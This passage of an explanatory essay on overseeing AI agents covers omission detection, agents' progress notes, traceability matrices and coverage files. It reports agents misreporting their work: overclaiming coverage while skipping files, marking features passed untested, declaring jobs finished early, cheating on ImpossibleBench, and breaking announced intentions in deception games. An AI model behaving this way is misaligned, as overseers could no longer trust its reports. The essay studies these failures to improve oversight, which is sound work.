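This experiment is somewhat circular, because the pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as Fox and colleagues created them. They respond that the cruder method's paired discrimination was about as good as the pipeline's, even though it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, and ten notes is a small sample.

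The rates also changed on real output. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of those with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

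The pipeline may also help less when the judge is better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, the pipeline caught 22.1% of notes with omissions, compared with 16.5% when Gemini answered the open question at the same rate of false alarms. Checking item by item therefore helped in both model families, but by different amounts, and none of these figures carries over directly to agents' reports.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

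Both methods fail when a note loses the main statement of a fact but repeats it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), close to the rate at which it flags clean notes.

In one of these notes, the examination section no longer records an important physical finding, but the doctor's assessment still refers to it. A check for whether the finding appears anywhere in the note would therefore pass. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading.

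The judge has some reason to pass these notes, since they still contain the information and lose less than the others. A clinician who reads to the end will often find the fact, but someone who reads only the examination section will think that the examination was normal. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

An overseer who only checks whether a report mentions every required item could also miss omissions. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully said it had enumerated every module of the payments service, and that statement might well have passed such a check even though the agent never opened some of the modules. The overseer has to check whether the agent did a particular piece of work, such as reading a module, and not just whether the report names the module.

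### Do people miss omissions too?

In the classic experiment on people, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed one group of mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The tree covered reasons a car might not start and had seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

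Another group got the same task with three of the branches missing. To fully account for the missing causes, they should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they assigned too few. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared possible reasons why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree and found that the main one was availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the tree is less likely to come to mind. In the experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors with incomplete trees, but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

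Fox and colleagues summarise a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which researchers planted omissions and objective errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught both about equally often, but only a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues infer that being much worse at catching omissions than errors may be peculiar to machine judges, though they ran no human comparison of their own. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, takes the more common view that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because they have to recognise what is absent.

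These findings may be compatible. The mechanics had to estimate how often things happen, which is different from finding a fault in a draft. A physician also has a good idea of what a message to a patient should contain and can compare the draft with that. Someone who asks an agent to review 519 backlog documents usually doesn't have a good idea of what the review should contain, so she is more like the mechanics with the incomplete tree. Having the source available may also help. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who could read the source document next to the note found 50.4% of the omissions.

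### What a blank row changes

A coverage file serves the same purpose for an agent's work as the fact list does for a clinical note. If the agent fills it in honestly, skipped work appears as a blank or as "skipped", so a person can see it and software can count it.

The markers in AbsenceBench worked similarly, but Fu and colleagues could insert them only because they knew where the gaps were. As Fox and colleagues point out, a judge with that information would already have the answer. A coverage file avoids this problem because every item gets a row before anyone knows which ones the agent will skip.

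If an agent falsely marks a checklist item "done", the overseer won't see a blank but can check that specific claim against the log, which is easier than looking for an omission in a page of prose.

A coverage file can expose only the omission of items on its required list, because an item that was never listed has no row to leave blank. Adding a row for "anything else" is unlikely to solve this, since the mechanics had a branch for "all other problems" and still put too little in it.

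## What do long-running agents already write down?

Agents that work for hours usually keep notes, because their developers want the work to continue after the context window fills up or the session crashes. Few of those developers designed the notes for auditing, but an overseer would still be able to tell from some of them that an item is missing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an experimental feature that produces something close to a coverage file.

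### Six kinds of note

| Note | Who writes it, and when | Who reads it | Would a missing item show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress log | The agent, at each pause or at the end of a session | The next session | No, unless the log also lists the work that remains |
| Task list in a tool | A person or an agent before the work starts, with updates as tasks finish | The agents, the scaffold and often the user | Yes, as an open task, if someone listed it |
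| Feature list | The first session, with later sessions updating the status | Every later session | Yes, as a feature that still fails, if the first session listed it |
| Handover summary | A model, when the context window fills or a session ends | The agent that carries on | Usually not |
| Decision log | The agent, when it makes a choice | Later sessions and reviewers | Only if the agent left the item out on purpose and recorded the choice |
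| Evaluator report | A second model, after a stage or a whole run | The agent that did the work | Yes, if the evaluator knew to look for it |

The Ralph loop, a short script that Osmani describes, combines a progress log with a task list. On each pass, the script picks an unfinished task from the list, calls the agent, runs tests, logs the result, and marks the task done, failed or blocked. The log records what happened on each pass, so a task that nobody started appears only on the list.

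Some teams keep the task list in a tool they already use. OpenAI's Symphony system monitors an issue tracker, keeps a separate agent on each open ticket until the task is finished, and restarts agents that crash. Skipped work therefore stays visible as an open ticket.

Handover summaries are the least useful kind of note for finding omissions. An agent that skipped a directory because it seemed unimportant will probably leave it out of the summary too. Codex may compact a long session automatically, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*. Osmani writes that over many context windows the goal is also summarised repeatedly. A requirement can therefore be lost from the goal as well as from the notes.

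Developers judge these summaries by how well the agent does afterwards. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), agents compacted their own context during BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. In OpenAI's *Codex as a platform*, keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 13.3% to 38.3%. Neither result shows what the summaries left out.

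Notes that work better as memory can also be shorter. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town. Its notes filled 31 files, and two of them, on caterpillar Pokémon, were nearly identical. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files and three gym badges. One of its notes recorded that a wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID at ALL x=9-28" and gave a step number. This entry is very useful to an auditor because it shows what the agent checked, over what range, and where to look in the log. The agent presumably kept it to avoid trying the wall again, but it has less reason to write down that it never opened a file.

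Decision logs can record what an agent leaves out on purpose, such as incomplete records it drops from a data analysis, along with its reason. They don't capture a file the agent forgot, because the agent never decided to leave it out.

What an evaluator report can reveal depends on what the evaluator compares the work with. In OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, a second model reads the transcript after each run and looks for evidence, such as command output or test results, that the agent has met its objective. Codex has a similar goal mode, and according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal also serves as the completion criteria. If the goal is "audit this repository", the criteria contain no list of files. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's goals separates the agent that works* reports that Anthropic advises users of the equivalent feature in Claude Code to name a measurable end state,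 such as a file count or an empty queue. Someone must count the files or queue the work before either can be used.

### Anthropic's list of failing features

Anthropic published the best-known feature list in November 2025, in the post that compares agents to engineers working in shifts. Its engineers had found that even Opus 4.5 could not build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request, and they saw two patterns of failure. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

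The scaffold therefore begins with a session that only sets up the project. This "initializer" uses the same model and tools as the "coding agent" that follows, with a different first prompt. It writes a start-up script for the application, a progress file, and a first commit in git, which stores successive versions of a project. It also expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai copy. Each entry has a category, a description such as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", the steps for testing it, and a "passes" field set to false.

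Every later session then follows much the same routine:

1. The agent checks which directory it is in and reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent git history.
2. It starts the application and tests that the basic functions still work, so that it can repair anything the last session broke.
3. It picks the most important feature that does not yet pass, and works on that one only.
4. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and changes "passes" to true if the test succeeds.
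5. It commits the code with a description of the change and adds a summary to the progress file.

The list is a better guide to whether the project is finished than the agent's own impression, because it includes the unbuilt features, which the agent can't see by looking around the application.

Each entry also starts at false, so it remains correct if a session forgets the feature or runs out of time. The agent has to change the entry to record unfinished work as done, whereas it can hide a gap in an ordinary final report by writing nothing.

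Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features complete without testing them properly. It might run tests on parts of the code, or send a request to the server, and not notice that the feature failed for a user. Giving Claude browser tools and explicitly telling it to use them improved its testing a great deal. Claude still could not see the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

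Anthropic gives no figures for how often sessions stopped early with and without the list, so the only evidence for it is the engineers' experience. Users can also change the list's length. According to PyPI's *autonomous coding*, a packaged copy of Anthropic's example code, the prompt for the first session asks for 200 features, and 20 to 50 are suggested for a quicker demonstration. An agent could pass every item on the shorter list and leave out much of what the longer one would have required.

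### A planner and an evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic described a successor with three roles. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through it as a user would. The first version divided the work into stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator wrote an agreement on what would count as done, as described in an earlier section. The agents communicated through files, with one agent writing a file and another responding to it.

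The engineer who built it compared it with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 and the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls, and nothing on the screen showed why. With three agents, the planner wrote a specification of 16 features over ten sprints, and the game was playable. According to a lecture by walkinglabs, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200.

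The evaluator's reports come closer to recording omissions than any of the builder's own notes. In a later test, the agents built a music production program. The evaluator praised the design but listed core features that were only for show. For example, users could not drag clips along the timeline and the instruments had no control panels, although the specification called for both. In a second round, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A builder could truthfully say that the program has a record button. The evaluator found the gap because it tried the button and had a specification to compare the program with.

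In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, decided they didn't matter, and approved the work. The problems were in its log, but an overseer who saw only the verdict would have missed them. The engineer spent several rounds reading those logs and rewriting the prompt. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

### What Anthropic removed as models improved

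Anthropic's engineers treat each part of a scaffold as an assumption that the model cannot do something alone. They remove a part when its assumption is no longer true, and they describe two cases where they did this.

The first was the context reset, which started a fresh session with a handoff file. It kept Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a tendency the engineers called "context anxiety". Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the three-agent scaffold ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction and no longer needed the handoff file.

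Sprints were removed next, when Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without them. The written agreements were part of the sprints, so they were presumably removed too. The evaluator then ran its checks after the build instead of grading each sprint.

The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator for work at the edge of the model's ability, but judged it an unnecessary expense for easier work.

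All these decisions depended on whether the application got worse. That is a sensible test for a builder, but a part that no longer improves the product can still be useful to an auditor. The commercial models in OverclaimBench had room for every file and still hid gaps. A model that can finish a job without a handoff file or a list of criteria may still give a poor account of what it skipped.

Anthropic explains in its later post on managed agents that compacting context and removing old tool results are irreversible, and that it is hard to know which details a later step will need. Its hosted service therefore keeps a fuller record in an append-only log. The agent can fetch any stretch of the log, for instance to reread what led up to an action, and after a crash a new copy of the scaffold can resume from the last event. Anthropic built the log for recovery and memory, but an overseer can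 also use it to check the agent's notes.

### Plans and decision logs at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which Codex wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents through about 1,500 pull requests in five months. An agent cannot use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or someone's head, so the team put its working knowledge into the repository beside the code.

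For complex work, the agents keep execution plans with progress and decision logs. Active and completed plans have separate folders. The repository also has a tracker for technical debt (shortcuts that will need fixing later) and a document with grades for each part of the product and a record of its gaps. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

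The debt tracker and the quality document are unusual because they list what is wrong or missing. But they cover the whole product, and they can include only gaps that someone has noticed. Most of the readers are agents too. People can review pull requests but don't have to, and the team has handed nearly all reviewing to other agents.

The Codex Manual suggests a plan template for long tasks, and Morph's *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)* describes one version in detail. This version requires a plan for any task likely to take more than about an hour. The progress section must be a checklist with timestamps. At every pause, the agent updates what is done and what remains, including within partly finished steps. In other sections, it records surprises with brief evidence and gives reasons for its decisions. At the end, the agent compares the outcome with the original purpose and lists the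 remaining gaps.

Unlike Anthropic's feature list, this template gives the agent a specific place to declare a gap. But the checklist comes from the agent's own plan, which may already cover less than the user asked for. The agent is also supposed to rewrite the affected sections when the scope changes and add a short note explaining why. If it narrows the scope halfway through, the finished checklist can look complete, and the overseer has to find that note or compare earlier versions of the file to see what was dropped.

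### One row for each piece of work

Notes for memory and notes for auditing are most alike when a job consists of many similar items. Osmani gives the example of an agent that spends four hours processing 200 documents and hits an error on the next one. Unless it has saved its progress, it has to start again. If it saves the name of each finished document, an overseer can compare those names with the full list.

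OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar experimental tool in Codex that takes a spreadsheet with one row per work item, such as a software package to review, and starts a separate subagent for each row. Each subagent must report its result exactly once. If it stops without reporting, the scaffold marks the row with an error. The exported file adds a status, the result and any error message to each original row.

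In this arrangement, the scaffold keeps the record. With one row per file, a lead agent in OverclaimBench would at least have had a row for any subagent that returned nothing. Separate reports may also avoid a problem the software company Cursor had when many agents wrote to shared files. According to Osmani, the locks that stopped the agents from overwriting one another became a bottleneck.

The Codex file still falls short of a full coverage file. In OpenAI's example, the agent creates its own list of components to review, so it could miss one. Each subagent then returns a risk, a summary and a follow-up action, with no field for evidence, so it could fill in all three after barely looking at its component.

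The security firm Trail of Bits ran into a different form of this weakness when its engineers used Codex to look for bugs in widely used open-source software. Codex tended to skip part of a codebase even when they asked it to read everything. The engineers built a tool called aicov, described in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), that tracks which lines the agent has read. Unlike the other notes here, this record does not depend on what the agent writes down.

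### How well the notes would serve an auditor

An auditor needs a list of required items, a status for each one, pointers to evidence and an outside record. None of these designs supplies all four, though the lists come closest.

Even a list gives limited information if its status field has only two values. When a feature still has "passes" set to false, the overseer can't tell whether the agent never started it, tried and failed, or decided that the user didn't need it. The Ralph loop's "failed" and "blocked" statuses are more useful because they distinguish work that went wrong from work that is waiting on something else.

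The notes contain even less evidence that the work was done. Anthropic's feature entries describe how to test a feature but have no place for the result, so an overseer who doubts an entry marked "true" has to search the log for the test. Agents using the Codex template are asked to include short extracts from logs or command output, but they paste these in themselves, so a reader still needs the original to check that the extracts are genuine.

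Scaffold developers could make the search easier by giving agents a dedicated tool for status changes. *Agent Harness Design* points out that an ordinary command reaches the scaffold as a string of text, while a dedicated tool supplies named fields that the scaffold can log and replay. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that need auditing, which seem to include marking an item "done".

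Git offers a partial outside record of when an agent changed a status and what code it changed at the same time. This is useful for projects where every item ends in new code, but it is little help with a review, because opening a file doesn't create a commit. To check a review, the overseer needs the tool-call log or a tracker like aicov.

The hardest condition to meet is that the list is complete. In Anthropic's setup, the first session writes the feature list from the user's request, and every later session relies on it. The entries have no field linking a feature to the part of the request it came from. If the first session overlooked a sentence in the request, all 200 features could pass without revealing the omission.

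## How does a traceability matrix expose missing work, and does the method suit agents?

Engineers who build safety-critical software use a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it. An empty cell shows where something is missing. Anthropic's feature list lacks links of this kind. The method also suits an agent whose job consists of items that someone can list, such as the files in a folder, but it suits open-ended research much less well.

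### Six requirements for an infusion pump

Suppose a team is writing software for an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein. The team has six requirements and records which code file and which tests belong to each.

| Requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Deliver the drug at the rate the nurse sets | rate.c | T1, T2 |
| R2: Sound an alarm if the tube blocks | alarm.c | T3 |
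| R3: Stop after the full dose | dose.c | (empty) |
| R4: Warn the nurse when the battery runs low | (empty) | (empty) |
| R5: Lock the keypad while the pump is running | keypad.c | T4 |
| R6: Record every change of rate | history.c | T5 |
| (empty) | remote.c | (empty) |

R4 has no code, so nobody has built the battery warning. R3 has code but no test, so nobody knows whether the pump stops when it should. The file remote.c, which lets someone change the rate over the hospital's network, matches no requirement. It might be left over from a prototype or be a useful feature that nobody wrote down, but either way the team never decided that the pump should have it.

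Forward tracing follows a requirement's links to the code and tests, so the team would use it to find the gaps at R3 and R4. Backward tracing starts from code or a test and looks for the requirement behind it, which would lead the team to remote.c. NASA's *SWE-052*, the handbook page on the agency's tracing rule, calls elements with no requirement behind them "orphans". The project team has to discuss whether it needs each one and, if so, add the missing requirement.

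The coverage ratio summarises the forward trace:

coverage = requirements with at least one link ÷ all requirements on the list

For code, the pump's coverage is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. For tests, it is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The team could raise the test figure to 80% by deleting R4 from the list, without writing a test. The ratio also gives R3, which protects the patient from an overdose, the same weight as R6. And a link to a test doesn't mean the software passed it, so NASA suggests another column for the result (passed, failed or not yet tested).

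### Where regulators expect a matrix

Aviation has the best-known traceability rules. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, writes that the DO-178B standard was for about two decades the main route to regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration does not require manufacturers to use the standard. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), it is one acceptable way to show compliance, but a manufacturer that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects, including tracing. Reviewers check for links in both directions between high-level and low-level requirements, between low-level requirements and source code, and from requirements through test cases and test procedures to test results.

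Other industries have similar rules. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, lists standards that call for tracing in cars (ISO 26262), railways, spacecraft and medical devices. NASA requires six kinds of link for software in its classes A, B and C, including links from requirements to the hazards they address. Projects in classes D and F can omit the links from requirements to design and from design to code, but they must still link requirements to the tests or other checks that verify them.

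Reviewers use the links to follow an argument that the product is safe. In *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance*, Jones, who spent 25 years at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalls that the links were essential to his confidence in a manufacturer's claims. He now works for a company in the medical-software business, which has an interest in the subject. NASA reports that in its Orbital Space Plane project, the contractors' matrices included links but did not make clear why each requirement existed or which part of the system would meet it, so reviewers could not understand what work the contractors had done.

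Manufacturers often fail to meet traceability requirements. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the tracing information in ten submissions that manufacturers prepared for the FDA. It found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety promptly. *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) adds that every submission showed some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, some were redundant, and some connected items at an unhelpful level of detail. A later analysis of seven projects from the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems.

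The manufacturers in these ten submissions left gaps in their tables even though they knew a regulator would read them, so an agent's developers should not expect a good coverage file merely because they asked for one. Ten submissions is a small sample, though, and poor records do not prove that a device was unsafe.

### Do trace links improve the work?

The best experimental evidence concerns developers who change existing software. *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes an experiment by Mäder and Alexander Egyed in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, with trace links for only half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect how well they solved the problem, not their programming skill. With links, they were on average 24% faster at a task and produced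 50% more correct solutions.

Those effects are large, but they show only that links help a developer find the right place in the code. Mäder and Egyed did not test whether a matrix helps a reviewer notice more missing work.

Patrick Rempel and Mäder then studied medium and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a given development activity and compared the result with the number of defects. Traceability had a statistically significant effect on the defect rate, which Mäder takes as evidence that it improves quality. But the researchers did not decide which components got links, so part of the effect could come from careful developers who both record more links and make fewer mistakes.

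The argument that a matrix exposes omissions therefore rests more on how the table works than on experiments. It holds only if the filled cells are correct and the empty ones indicate missing work.

### When the table misleads

An empty cell can mean that nobody did the work, or that nobody recorded the link. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports that researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology, working with a large telecommunications company, found that the links between its requirements and its tests were missing. Without those links, a company cannot measure how many of its requirements it has tested.

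Practitioners told Cleland-Huang that tracing is often an afterthought, done mainly for compliance. She partly blames the certifying bodies, which tend to ask for links between almost every pair of document types and give weak reasons for them. Manufacturers deliver only some of the links, and they learn that this is enough when the certifiers accept the result. A link added months later also depends on what the person adding it remembers or can work out. Cleland-Huang sees more promise in capturing links as a by-product of the work, for example by requiring developers to tag each work request with the code they wrote for it.

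Links also go stale. Suppose the team changes R2 so that the alarm must sound within five seconds of a blockage instead of ten. T3 still fills its cell, but it tests the old limit. The tracing tool jamb, which follows a medical software standard, stores a hash (a short code computed from an item's text) with each link to that item. When someone edits the item, the stored hashes no longer match, and jamb marks those links "suspect" until a person has reviewed them. NASA reports that on the International Space Station, changes to requirements often failed to reach all the affected subsystems, which delayed integration and increased the cost of rework.

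A link can be up to date and still be wrong. T3 might check only that the alarm is loud enough, not that a blocked tube sets it off. Rempel notes that people create most links by hand and that their mistakes often go undetected. Neither the coverage ratio nor a hash distinguishes a wrong link from a correct one, so someone has to open T3 and compare it with R2.

### Language models that fill in the links

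Because people neglect the links, researchers have tried to recover them automatically. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) trained a classifier on six open-source projects to link code commits to the issues they addressed. More than 89% of the links it added were correct, and it found half of the missing ones.

Language models have since improved on older methods. *Natural Language–Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro additional information beyond the wording of the requirements and the code. Across twelve open-source projects, its F1 score averaged 8.84% higher than the best earlier method's. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, and current models may well do better.

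For a reviewer looking for missing work, a wrong link is worse than a missing one. If the software overlooks the link between R5 and T4, the reviewer will look for a test and find it. But a wrong link between R3 and T1 fills the empty cell that was the only sign that nobody has tested whether the pump stops. When 89% of the added links are correct, about one in nine is wrong. A model can save people a lot of searching, but a reviewer who relies on empty cells should confirm any link that fills one.

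V-Model Extension's *DO-178C Traceability* describes another approach, in which AI drafts the documents and scripts verify the matrix. The tool also imports measurements of how much of the code the tests ran into the matrix, so a reviewer can follow a requirement to a test procedure, its result and its coverage. A script can check that a test exists and passed, but it is much harder for a script to establish that the test was a good one.

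### The fields of a coverage file

In a coverage file, the items on the required list take the place of the requirements, and evidence of the agent's work takes the place of the code and tests. Each row needs five fields:

- Item: the exact name of one thing on the required list. NASA advises listing each requirement once and giving it a unique identifier, and the same applies here.
- Status: how far the agent got with the item.
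- Evidence pointer: the log entry, line range or test result that supports the status.
- Reason if skipped: why the agent decided to leave the item out.
- Time: when the agent last changed the status.

For the billing-service audit, three rows might look like this:

| Item | Status | Evidence pointer | Reason if skipped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cards/storage.py | Read in full | Log entries 41–42, lines 1–310 | | 10:42 |
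| refunds/history.py | Searched | Log entry 57, search for "card_number" | | 10:51 |
| archive/old_export.py | Skipped | Log entry 63, search for uses of this file | No other file uses it | 11:05 |

The pointer in the third row supports the reason, so a user who doubts that the file is unused can check the search. A pointer is useful only if the overseer can open what it refers to. NASA describes a case in which reviewers needed about six months to get limited access to a project's files, and even that access was not enough for their analysis tools.

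The time recorded in each row shows whether the agent filled in the file as it worked or all at the end. Rows written at the end may be based on a compacted summary, much as an engineer who adds links late relies on memory. If the agent also edits files during the job, each row could store a hash of the file version the agent read, so that a later change would make the row suspect.

Agents have an advantage over the engineers here. Cleland-Huang wanted the work itself to produce the links, and an agent's scaffold already records every tool call, so it could supply the time and the entry number and leave the agent to fill in the status and the reason. A person would find it tedious to keep a row for each of 519 documents, but an agent would use only some extra tokens.

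When the items come from a written request rather than a folder listing, each row should also quote the sentence it came from. Anyone can then trace forward from the request to find sentences with no rows, and an overseer could use this check to catch a requirement that Anthropic's first session had missed.

Backward tracing also works for agents, though it reveals work that nobody asked for, not skipped work. If the log shows that the agent changed a configuration file, and no row in the coverage file accounts for the change, the overseer has found an orphan like remote.c. The user can then decide whether to keep the change.

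### Why "done" needs to be several statuses

The sample rows use "read in full", "searched" and "skipped". Every row should start with the remaining status, "not reached", just as every entry in Anthropic's feature list starts as false.

"Read in full" should mean that every line of the file appeared in the agent's tool results. "Searched" means that the agent saw only the lines a search returned. A search for "card_number" will miss a line that stores the same number under the name "pan", an abbreviation used in the payments industry. If a file read in full and a file only searched were both marked "checked", the user would have no reason to look at the second one again. In OverclaimBench, many agents that had touched every file had read less than half of the text.

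Aviation engineers make a comparable distinction about tests. V-Model Extension explains that DO-178C assigns software a level, with more critical levels requiring more thorough tests. Level C tests must run every statement in the code. Level B tests must also cover the outcomes of every decision, and level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can independently affect the outcome. An engineer who reads that a program has "statement coverage" therefore knows how much testing that implies and what it leaves out.

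"Skipped" and "not reached" both describe a file the agent did not read, but only "skipped" records a decision. The user can look at the agent's reason for skipping a file and overrule it. If the agent never reached the file, it needs another session to read it.

The final report can then give a total for each status. Suppose the agent read 61 of the 100 files in full, searched 27, skipped 5 and did not reach 7. It could truthfully report that it had examined 88% of the files, but the four totals show that it read only 61 in full.

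Jobs that produce something need different status labels. For a new application, these could be "not started", "built but not tested", "failed its test" and "passed its test". They would distinguish the battery warning from the dose limit, where a single "incomplete" label would cover both.

### Where the method fits badly

It is hard to decide how much each item should cover. One row per file can't show which questions the agent considered while reading it. If the audit involves five security questions, a full record for 100 files has 500 cells, and few users will read it. For small projects with the same problem, NASA suggests tracing the most important requirements fully and the rest lightly or not at all. It warns that a team may wrongly rate a critical requirement as unimportant and leave a dangerous gap. An agent that rates its own items could make the same mistake.

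A matrix can miss faults in how items interact, even when every row is complete. NASA attributes the loss of its Mars Climate Orbiter in part to inadequate verification of requirements, which left one part of the system working in metric units and another in imperial. Each part could still have had a complete row. In a code audit, an agent can read two files in full and not notice that one passes unencrypted data to the other, which assumes the data is encrypted. Adding a row for the connection between the files would help, but someone would first have to know that the connection matters.

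Other tasks can be complete before the agent has checked every item. An agent debugging a crash can reasonably stop once it has found and confirmed the cause, and the files it never opened are not omissions. A coverage file that marked them "not reached" would only distract the user.

The method is hardest to apply to open-ended research. If a company asks an agent to find out why customers are leaving, the agent starts without a list of sources to read or explanations to consider. It can make a list as it goes, but covering 40 out of 40 sources then means only that it read everything it had decided to read. Engineers have a milder form of this problem, since new requirements often emerge during design. NASA has the team add them to the matrix after confirming that they are within the project's scope, but a research agent often has to work out the scope as part of the task.

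Backward tracing is still possible in research, because it starts from what the agent wrote. Each claim in the report can have a pointer to its source. Cleland-Huang suggests something similar for safety work, where engineers could concentrate on connecting hazards, claims and supporting evidence instead of linking every document to every other. In a research report, such links would expose an unsupported conclusion but not an explanation the agent never considered, because there would be no claim to trace back.

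## Does it help to write the list before acting?

An agent that reports covering 40 out of 40 sources may have written its list after it stopped reading and included only the sources it had covered. Requiring the list before the agent opens the first source makes dropped items easier to find, as long as someone keeps the original list and compares it with the outcome. There is less reason to think that this makes the agent's final report more accurate, and an agent that writes its own list may leave items out from the start.

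### What the order changes

Suppose the agent auditing the billing service writes its coverage file at the end. It could list the 88 files it opened, mark each one "read in full" or "searched", and hand over a table with no blanks and no false entries. If the coverage file had already listed 100 files when the agent started, 12 would still be marked "not reached", and the agent could hide the gap only by deleting rows or entering statuses that don't match the log.

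It also helps to write down observations as they are made. An agent that notes a missing permission check hours after opening the file may be relying on a summary, and by then it knows what its report will conclude. Similarly, an agent that has to give its reason for a command before running it can't adjust the reason to suit the result.

However, an advance statement doesn't bind the agent. *When Agents Lie* describes repeated games in which three frontier models wrote down a private intention, announced a move to the other players and then acted. When a model broke its announcement, its private intention usually showed that it had planned to. Under the conditions with the most deception, this was true in more than 90% of cases. Players in such games can gain by misleading one another, so this figure is weak evidence about file reviews. But the games do show that an agent can state a plan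 it already intends to break.

### Making the scaffold enforce the order

An agent can ignore an instruction to write notes first, but a scaffold can refuse to act until the note exists. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a scaffold that does this for every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system):

1. The agent submits the command with a type, chosen from a list of seven such as "collect-info" or "change-state", and a reason of at least 20 characters.
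2. The scaffold rejects the command if either is missing or malformed, and the agent has to resubmit it.
3. The scaffold runs the command and compares the files before and after.
4. It flags any contradiction, such as a supposedly read-only command that changed a file.
5. It adds the declaration, the output and any flags to a journal that the agent can't edit.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested required reasons and an automatic check for contradictions on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open-weight models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. Human readers could identify the cheating in 44 of them from the agent's stated reasons. The automatic check found contradictions in only three runs, all among those 44. Almost all the benefit therefore came from making the agent write down its reasons. But the researchers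 did not run the tasks without required reasons, so it is unclear how many of these cheats an ordinary transcript would have revealed.

A rule that agents must explain their commands can't catch skipped work, because an agent that never opens a file has no command to explain. To expose omissions, the scaffold has to block a step that the agent can't avoid, such as its first edit or its final report. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested this kind of block by preventing agents from using any tool that changes data until a required verification had succeeded. None of the 467 calls to these tools ran before verification, compared with 4.3% without the block. The agents completed 49.0% of tasks with the block and 46.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A stricter scaffold that led the agent through fixed phases let 4.4% of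 these calls run before verification and cut the completion rate to 20.0%.

A scaffold could use the same method to withhold the editing tools until the coverage file has a row for every file in the folder, and to block the final report until every row has a status. It could confirm that the rows exist, but not that the agent filled them in truthfully.

### Comparing plans, logs and reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 coding sessions gives the most detailed account of what happens to agents' plans. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and contain 355,942 tool calls. To compare plans, logs and reports, the researchers labelled each step as one of six types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, managing task lists and subagents, or other.

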